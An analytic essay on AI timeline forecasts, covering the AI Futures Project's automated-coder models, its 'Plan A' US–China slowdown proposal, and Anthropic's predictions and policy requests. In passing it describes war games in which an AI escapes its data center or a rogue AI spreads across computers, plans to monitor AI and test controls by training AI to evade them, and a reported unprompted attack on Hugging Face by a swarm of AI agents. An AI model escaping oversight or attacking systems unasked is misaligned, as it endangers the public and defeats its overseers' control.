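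Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months until 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2x | 12 months | 51 | November 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

This method's great advantage over time horizons is that its result depends much less on the threshold. Raising the uplift required for an automated coder from 20x to 32x would add only three or four months to the wait. The present uplift and its doubling time matter much more, and the evidence for both is thin. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Answers to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 averaged 4x, up from 1.25x in a staff survey seven months earlier. That implies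 a doubling time of about 2 months, or about 3.5 after correcting for an unusually strong new model. But the earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the later one reported a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought it was longer.

An AI that makes engineers 20 times as productive may still need them for a few tasks, and a company won't give up its engineers if even one of those tasks is essential. The full version of the model deals with this problem by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task. That assumption is plausible, but a skeptic would want evidence for it.

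Lifland and colleagues also tried forecasting by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. They were surprised that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder, and the agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than it would be if the inputs had been measured. Each forecaster guessed most of the inputs while already knowing roughly what date to expect, and the team concedes that it may have been "subconsciously biased". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own inputs for it.

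The same update cleared up an ambiguity in all the earlier forecasts, which hadn't consistently distinguished between what would happen and what would happen if only technical limits slowed AI down. The team now forecasts only the second, so its dates are default arrival dates in the strict sense.

### Grading the scenario

The forecast can also be checked without a model, by grading the scenario's dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give each numerical prediction a pace, where 1x means it came true on time and 0.5x means the world made half the expected progress. In February 2026 they averaged the results by category and got 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the type of average, with a headline figure of about 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these a worse indicator.

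By July a preliminary count had raised the headline figure to 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They had also changed the method slightly, removing old predictions and separating companies' internal use of AI from the public's, which may explain some of the increase since February.

AI 2027 begins its scenario in April 2025 and has coding automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that stretch takes 2.33 years and ends in mid-2027. At 60%, it ends in early 2028. At the February pace of 65%, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

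AI 2027's qualitative predictions have a mixed record. The February grading found most of them on schedule, and the scenario's section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. The section for mid-2026 did worse. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority in acquiring chips, and the team thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The team also doubts that the leading American companies are as secure as the scenario describes, since they can't yet protect themselves against their own AI agents. The largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the team had chosen.

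I put limited weight on the 75% pace as a guide to 2027. The graded predictions mostly cover a period in which the scenario extended existing trends, and the intelligence explosion comes afterwards. Progress that ran at three-quarters of the scenario's speed in the earlier period could still stall before the intelligence explosion, or speed up during it. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which would make extrapolating the 75% pace too optimistic unless AI's help with research made up for the slowdown.

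### How far the medians have moved

In the table below, "AGI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the team also calls TED-AI. "Coding" means the automated coder, except in April 2025, when Lifland forecast the superhuman coder instead.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: coding | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: coding | Lifland: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | – | 2027 | – | 2038 |
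| Mid-2024 | – | 2027 | – | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | – | 2027 | – | 2032 |
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early to mid-2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed | Little changed | Little changed |

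The AGI entries for April 2026 are calculated by subtracting a year and a half, the amount the team said its medians had moved. The August changes moved the dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about three years later between the start of 2025 and January 2026, then moved earlier again by about half that amount. His earlier changes were much larger. According to the AI Futures Project's published record, his forecasts in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070, and those in early 2020 implied 2050. By that November he gave even odds of passing a "point of no return" by 2030. Lifland's median was still 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after badly underestimating progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.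 Over the whole period these forecasts have mostly moved earlier, though the fact that they move is some reason to distrust them.

The project has shortened its timelines at least once more since August, prompted by a METR report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and presents this as a disagreement with the project, which presumably now puts it at 50% or more. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that milestone in August 2027. As recently as January, Kokotajlo's median for the easier step of automating coding was late 2029.

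## What do the authors of AI 2027 recommend, and how far does it depend on the date?

*AI 2027* describes two endings and recommends neither. In one, superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a small group gains power that nobody can take back. The same team at the AI Futures Project published its advice fifteen months later in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a verified slowdown by the United States and China and is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

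The team also wants governments to take some smaller steps now. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo mentions tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, paying for the equipment a future deal would need, and hiring officials who understand AI. Most of these would be sensible on almost any timeline, while the deal with China depends much more on the date.

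### Where the 2030 default comes from

The move from the end of 2027 in the first scenario to a default of 2030 in the second probably reflects the team's forecasts. They worked on the scenario for about a year, and about halfway through, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was December 2030.

By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier again. In the scenario, companies still employ plenty of programmers in 2028. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that events could go this way but would "probably go a bit faster", and he gave a 50% chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, expects slower progress, so the default date falls between their forecasts, though much closer to Kokotajlo's.

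### The calendar

Governments have to start preparing before they agree to a deal, because each side needs equipment that can show what the other's data centers are doing. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo's team puts the cost at only a few billion dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data center. Each government also has to know where its own chips are. If smugglers have brought thousands of chips into China and the Chinese government can't find them, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them.

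In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election, and the deal follows in 2029, about a year before takeoff would have begun. The two countries take joint control of new chips, track down existing ones (the team thinks they could find 98.5%) and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. They ban research in which AI rapidly improves AI. Companies have to publish how they train their models, though what customers do with the models stays private. Other countries join over the next year or two.

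The authors also want the United States and China to each be able to destroy the other's new data centers. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize the data centers without attacking the other's homeland. The authors want this because the world would keep building chips during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed in 2033, Kokotajlo thinks a company could make as much progress in perhaps a month as it would have made in a year in 2029. Destroying the newer chips would return everyone to roughly where they started.

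During the early 2030s, the two governments raise the limit on AI capability in step. They stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as good as the best human experts, which companies would otherwise have reached in 2030. The authors chose this level because they think people could still control such AI, even if its goals were somewhat wrong, by keeping it in secure data centers and monitoring it with rival companies' models. The AI would also be good enough to do research.

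The team wants the extra decade mainly for that research. First, researchers would test their controls by training AI to evade them. Then they would work out how to make expert-level AI reliably honest, even if they couldn't guarantee its honesty in every situation. Finally, they would have vast numbers of these systems design more intelligent AI that people could trust. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he thinks a few years might be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

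Life would still change quickly in the meantime. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37.

The length of the slowdown is less precise than the title suggests. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had modeled the best length, and that he had forgotten the result but it was close to ten years, which was also a round number. He would choose the actual length at the time, and pause for longer if alignment was going badly or the deal looked stable. Alexander said the scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040 partly to keep the story moving. By then, humans in the scenario have given AI they trust the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so he worries less about the deal collapsing and would accept waiting until 2100 if the AI advised it.

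### The other plans

The scenario also describes four other choices that an American president might face in 2028 or 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | How long it delays superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About ten years |
| B | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI | The length of the American lead, plus whatever sabotage adds |
| C | Slows down a little and accepts that China is catching up ("burn the lead") | A few months |
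| D | Races at full speed | Not at all |
| S | Shuts down the development of new AI, with other countries | As long as the agreement lasts |

B, C and D can each be a first choice or a fallback if talks fail. In the team's short versions, talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. None of the three needs China's consent, so a president could adopt any of them at short notice. In any year, the time that B and C gain depends on how far ahead American companies are. A six-month lead in 2035 would allow no more time for safety research than a six-month lead in 2028, though researchers might know more by then.

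Plan S lets companies keep running their existing models. It resembles MIRI's proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would delay superintelligence until people can build it safely. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown would eventually break down and the race would resume, with less accomplished in the meantime. He also worries that a secret project could overtake everyone else during the shutdown. But he said he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable than the plan he now favors.

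### If takeoff comes before the deal

By Kokotajlo's numbers, Plan A has about an even chance of being too late. He gives a 50% chance that AI will have taken over all AI research by the end of 2028, and the president elected that November doesn't take office until January 2029. If companies automate coding in 2027, the current administration will have to decide, probably before the verification equipment is ready. If they automate it in 2028, the equipment might just be ready, but officials would be negotiating inspections during an election while AI research sped up. If the automated coder arrives in mid-2030, Lifland's April median, a deal in 2029 would come at least six months before it.

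The AI 2027 team has run about 100 war games, most of which begin a few months before AI automates AI research. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, usually after a disaster such as an AI escaping from its data center, and usually too late. Three or four games ended with an international shutdown in force, a secret government project racing ahead on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI moving between other people's computers. The players mostly share the team's interests, so the games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show why a plan that begins with a crisis might not have much time left to work.

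Kokotajlo has already changed his advice. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Companies currently use perhaps half their computing power for research and training, and he suggests requiring them to use 80% of their total to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. The rule wouldn't need many inspectors, and he thinks China wouldn't catch up much because so much of its progress comes from copying American work.

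That rule could delay takeoff substantially. Suppose takeoff would otherwise come at the end of 2028 and the rule took effect in January 2027. The remaining two years of progress would take 32 months at three-quarters of the original pace and 48 months at half, which moves takeoff to about September 2029 or the end of 2030. If the rule took effect a year later, takeoff would move to about May or December 2029. A new president would take office before any of these dates, but only about three months before the earliest. Kokotajlo offered his percentages off the top of his head, so this arithmetic is more useful for showing how much the rule would have to slow progress to produce these delays than for predicting how much it would.

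### If takeoff comes in 2035

If companies don't automate coding until 2035, the simplest response is to delay every date in the plan by about five years. The deal would come around 2034, the pause around 2040 and superintelligence around 2045. The authors want to prevent a fast takeoff, which would be just as dangerous then. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a companion scenario, similarly says that its own story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on timelines and would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

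Governments would have to recognize when takeoff was a year away, which would be difficult. Kokotajlo follows the evidence more closely than almost any politician will, and his median has still moved by years in both directions since early 2025. A government that took the 2030 default literally would sign the deal in 2029. If takeoff was actually due in 2035, the deal would have to last six years before it prevented anything. Over those years, while both countries paid for data centers abroad and American companies gave away their research, politicians could easily conclude that the threat was imaginary.

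The case for the cheaper preparations depends much less on the date. Even if nobody needs verification equipment until 2034, building it early costs little and leaves time to find its faults. So a government whose median forecast is in the 2030s could accept most of the list for 2027 and put off the deal, as long as it kept watching for signs of an earlier takeoff.

A slow takeoff would damage the plan more than a late one. Alexander concedes that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters". One reader at Astral Codex Ten objected that the slowdown would then do harm, because it would delay the inventions for no reason. Another wished that the authors had thought more about what to do if AI's improvement of AI stalls. This complaint is fair, because if progress is gradual anyway, rivals can catch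 up without anyone being forced to publish research, and a ban on rapid self-improvement prevents nothing.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised a different problem. The plan lets two governments decide which algorithms count as safe and who may use how much computing power, and someone with longer timelines might not think the benefits justify that. Kokotajlo completely disagreed. He thinks publishing research and banning sudden leaps would make it harder for any president or chief executive to seize power through AI, so the plan would be worth having even if AI were easy to control. He still assumes such leaps are possible, which again depends more on takeoff than on the year.

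### The odds

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. He thinks the alternatives are worse, and that under present conditions people would more likely than not lose control of AI.

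As a rough outside comparison, the forecasting site Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed in July 2025 a 19% chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, and Plan A would need far more than that, so the top of the authors' range looks generous, though the forecast is more than a year old. The dates are more discouraging than the totals, because slightly more than half of the 40% comes after 2030, by which time, in the authors' scenario, superintelligence would already exist without a deal.

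### Is ten years the right delay?

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Arms control agreements don't last. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The team calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion in secret. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI on a university's computers, and inspectors could not hope to find every set of computers that size. A long delay would leave humanity exposed to pandemics and nuclear war without help from better AI.

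Some of the plan's supporters think ten years is too short. A LessWrong staff member who had worked on the scenario for months wrote on the forum that he preferred either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve. He thought the second option might provide 15 to 30 years. A member of the AI Futures Project team replied that this version was one of about five plans as good as the published one.

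Another commenter asked why two governments willing to go this far wouldn't dismantle the chip industry. They could destroy the factories and the machines that make their equipment. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and retraining the best AI would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another. This is a strong answer to the worry about decay, because the delay would not depend on the treaty surviving. The team replied that dismantling the industry might well be better than Plan A, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any. The commenter expected spies to find such a project and understood that most chips wear out after about five years anyway, but neither side had numbers that settled the question.

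One critic hoped that a long halt would let humanity make itself more intelligent before building superintelligence. A member of the team answered that raising the whole world's intelligence substantially would take at least 40 years, even if everything went quickly. Anyone who considers that essential would therefore find 2040 too early for superintelligence, and probably 2060 too.

### Can governments move fast enough?

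The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry also doubted that officials could hold back algorithmic progress. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI subtly smarter. An American agency of 200 people, busy with other complaints, takes weeks to raise the matter with India, and by then European and American companies have copied the method. He thought regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, whereas they could count factories and chips.

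The AI 2027 authors had hoped that mandatory publication would help, since a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that it must give to its rivals. But another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had accepted on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress. That makes the story about the Indian company more worrying. The expected speed of takeoff matters too, because a regulator who is two months late loses much more if a year's progress takes a month than if it takes a year.

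A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that politicians would think in these terms by 2028. He thought most of them treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that if voters are angry enough at AI companies, a government takeover would be easier to promise than a treaty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept, but that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment.

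Kokotajlo replies that the terms are negotiable. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in chips, and it could ask for more in return. He also thinks people in Washington judge what is possible now better than what will be possible after AI has changed things, which they judge poorly. He points out that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to blocking the release of a Claude model, and that an American alliance with the Soviet Union was unthinkable until Hitler invaded the country. Both examples show that governments can change course quickly under pressure. But on his timeline the pressure may come from the takeoff itself, and a government that changes its mind then would still need a year or two to prepare the verification equipment.

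## When does Anthropic expect powerful AI, and what does it ask of governments?

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House when it expected "powerful AI", its term for AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners, and gave the public a firmer date. Dario Amodei calls such AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" because a company could run millions of copies at once.

### From "could" to "expect" and back

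The date goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. Five months later, in a news post about its advice for the government's AI Action Plan, Anthropic cited the essay for a much stronger claim: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

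AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out the mismatch in a footnote to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). He also noted the submission's unhedged prediction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. He took this to mean a probability of perhaps 80% by then, and thought someone could believe that while giving powerful AI only a 25% chance of arriving by early 2027.

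"We expect" suggests at least even odds, and anyone can check the prediction in the middle of 2027, whereas nothing that happens in 2027 could disprove "could emerge as soon as". The difference in wording also matters to an official deciding what to spend. A one-in-four chance of powerful AI within two years is enough reason to hire people who can test it, since that costs little, but it is a weaker reason to build dozens of power stations on the same schedule.

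Amodei's wording became less definite in 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI able to build the next generation by itself might be "only 1–2 years away" (quoted on Glenn Lockwood's website). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028. On its 2026 policy page, *Policy*, Anthropic says it expects powerful AI "in the next few years".

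In the latest statement, from 30 November 2026, Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor without human help but may be able to "in the near future" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). All of these statements are compatible with the submission, which only says "could". But someone who still expected powerful AI by early 2027 probably wouldn't have written in June 2026 that it needed another year or two.

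### What Anthropic wanted in March 2025

Of Anthropic's requests, the one for electricity depended most on the date. Anthropic projected that by 2027 a cluster training a single frontier model would draw about 5 gigawatts (GW). Several companies would need such clusters, plus more power to run the finished models, so Anthropic asked for 50 GW of new capacity for the AI industry by 2027. It also asked for faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, and data centers on federal land. The deadline ruled out large new nuclear plants, which take a decade to build by Aschenbrenner's figures.

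The target only partly fits the forecast. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, companies would have trained it before most of the 50 GW existed, and the new capacity would mainly go to running it and training its successors. The 5 GW figure also looks early, since IFP projected clusters of that size only by 2030. On its 2026 policy page, Anthropic still asks for faster permits for gas, geothermal and nuclear power, but it doesn't give a number of gigawatts or a year.

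Anthropic expected dramatic advances within two to four years, and biological weapons and hacking were among its main worries. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, hire specialists and obtain classified computers, so that officials could judge the evidence when it came. As an example of such evidence, it cited DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It didn't yet ask for compulsory tests. A government that expected powerful AI in 2040 would want a testing team too, but it could let the institute close and build a better one later.

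Anthropic made three specific requests about chip exports. It asked the government to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which the rules then allowed. It wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that needed no license, then 1,700 H100 chips, or about $40 million. Such controls help most over a short period, because with more time China can learn to make its own chips. Anthropic's near date for powerful AI therefore strengthens the case for the controls, though Amodei would probably want them anyway. He wrote in June 2026 that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

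Laboratory security supports the same policy, because a thief who copies a frontier model gets the benefit of all the chips that trained it. Anthropic asked for classified channels between companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and new standards for protecting data centers. It also wanted procurement to cover every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, with agencies identifying these cases and providing AI for them. It asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers in full, which makes sense if there isn't time to wait for new ones.

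### Why transparency stopped being enough

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Such laws make companies publish their safety procedures and test results. Anthropic changed its position in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page introducing its new proposals, states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

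Amodei says Anthropic was cautious about regulation in 2023 and 2024 because, although it believed AI might one day help to make biological weapons or slip out of human control, it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then could have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the real risks. He says this had happened with Anthropic's voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort. So the company backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would at least produce evidence for better laws later.

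He thinks Claude Mythos Preview provided the evidence, because it found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Since March 2025, Anthropic's forecast has, if anything, moved later, but its requests of governments have become much stronger. The company seems to have responded more to what it saw a model do than to when it expected powerful AI.

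Amodei now wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft out of the sky. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, provided they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to:

- test for four dangers, namely biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse
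- publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it
- report serious safety incidents within 15 days
- protect their models against theft by outsiders and by their own staff

The government would also get some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic leaves the design open, and one option would require the agency to go to court first.

The time needed to pass and carry out these policies fits poorly with Amodei's timeline. He says Congress can take several years to act, and that even recent government action is at least a year behind the technology. Under the framework, companies would have six months after enactment to engage an evaluator. If Congress had started in June 2026 and finished in a year, which would be fast, independent reviews would begin around the end of 2027, halfway through the period in which he thinks powerful AI is likely. The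 framework also recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, and Anthropic admits that the most important of these "take years to build". If Amodei's dates are right, many of them would not be ready until after powerful AI arrived.

In June he wrote that the strongest systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and would then need harsher controls. He didn't ask for those controls yet because he didn't want governments to act before the evidence supported it. Three months later he asked for a slowdown.

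### Asking for an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that, since roughly that summer, AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

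He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models have the faults that researchers need to study, so extra time would be more useful now. He argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety.

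His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Democratic countries and their companies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments try to reach an understanding with China. He recognized that legislation might come too late, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reported that 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed a request for the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI.

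OpenAI's chief executive agreed with the aim. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Beijing's reaction isn't surprising, because Amodei's plan doesn't include China until its last step and keeps the chip controls.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly better model, a company couldn't use it to make future models more capable. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least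 six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It is much less substantial as a delay to dangerous AI. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the legal wait generously assume that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

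These are medians from wide distributions, and other parts of the proposed law might add to the delay. Even so, the waiting period would provide well under half of the shorter delay Amodei asked for in September. Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international deal.

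### Greenblatt's test

Anthropic never said how to recognize powerful AI, so Greenblatt worked out what its description implied. Such a system should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It should also be able to take over the remote scientific work within most laboratories and companies, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It wouldn't need to do this everywhere at once, since there might not be enough chips. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

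He didn't want to wait that long to find out, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then. He based this on the scenario in *AI 2027*, where a comparable system appears in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. That left 27 months of the scenario's progress to fit into the roughly 17 months before Anthropic's date, so he shortened the scenario's intervals to roughly 60% of their length.

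| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | About half of tasks that take an engineer an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
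| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt gave this outcome about a 6% chance. He expected AI in December 2026 to roughly match the March 2026 row, because METR's trend implied tasks of about 16 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. He halved METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own, messier work. He also thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only 70%, so automation wouldn't put progress back on schedule until very late. He thought powerful AI could come one to four years after engineering was automated.

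The objection he took most seriously was that AI had gone from barely able to do independent software work to decent at it in a year and a half. Another year and a half of similar progress might be enough to automate the work fully, regardless of the trend lines. He accepted this as a reason to be less certain. But even if AI fully automated engineering at the companies by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

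The test's weakness is that Anthropic didn't choose the milestones, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could reject all of them. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, which suits a company that bases its forecast on scaling laws. He also asked Anthropic to publish its own milestones.

### Where the forecast stands

Progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected but too slow to meet the forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour and a half and that Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, managed 12-hour tasks, which is three doublings in a year. By February 2026, AI was already most of the way to the 16 hours that Greenblatt expected in December.

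If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 114 hours, or nearly three working weeks, in March 2027. Greenblatt's halving reduces that to about a week and a half of a company's own work. His table has AI doing most two-week tasks by June 2026, so on this measure the trend in Anthropic's figures is at least nine months behind the schedule that its news post implied. Anthropic says only that AI could do tasks lasting weeks at some point in 2027.

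The evidence on speed is more favorable to Anthropic. In the April 2026 survey, its staff estimated an average speed-up of 4x, above the table's June figure of almost 3x. But those estimates were self-reported, and METR's study found 1.2x at most. Greenblatt had said in advance that if AI matched the June row on both speed and task length, he would raise his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%.

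The share of code that AI writes is a poorer guide. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt believed the 90% prediction had failed. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". Greenblatt's larger complaint was that even when Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, in late 2025, staff said it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

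Other researchers doubt that Anthropic's evidence shows anything unusual. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about AI that improves itself. Another skeptic, Giansiracusa, told the magazine that he expected progress to continue and perhaps speed up, but saw no fundamental change. The task lengths fit his view and Anthropic's equally well, since a steady trend can't show whether progress is about to accelerate.

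Late 2026 is nearly over, and Amodei himself says AI can't yet build its successor alone. For the "we expect" version to pass Greenblatt's test, companies would probably need to automate AI research almost completely in the next seven months. That looks very unlikely, though the forecast might be off by only a year or two. The more careful sentence in the submission won't be proved wrong either way, and the prediction about the current administration has two more years to come true.

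### A reason to hurry, and a reason to build

Amodei uses his short timeline to argue that governments are too slow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) read his January essay as a warning of civilization-level damage without "smart, speedy intervention". If powerful AI is one or two years away and a law takes several, governments have to start legislating before they are sure what they are regulating.

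The same date helps to justify Anthropic's decision to build frontier AI. Lawfare quotes the company calling its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. This argument depends more on the claim that others will build powerful AI anyway than on the year it arrives, but a near date strengthens it. If powerful AI were twenty years away, Anthropic could study safety on weaker models for a decade and build frontier models later. If several rivals are only months behind, its withdrawal would delay powerful AI very little, and it would lose its influence over how they build it.

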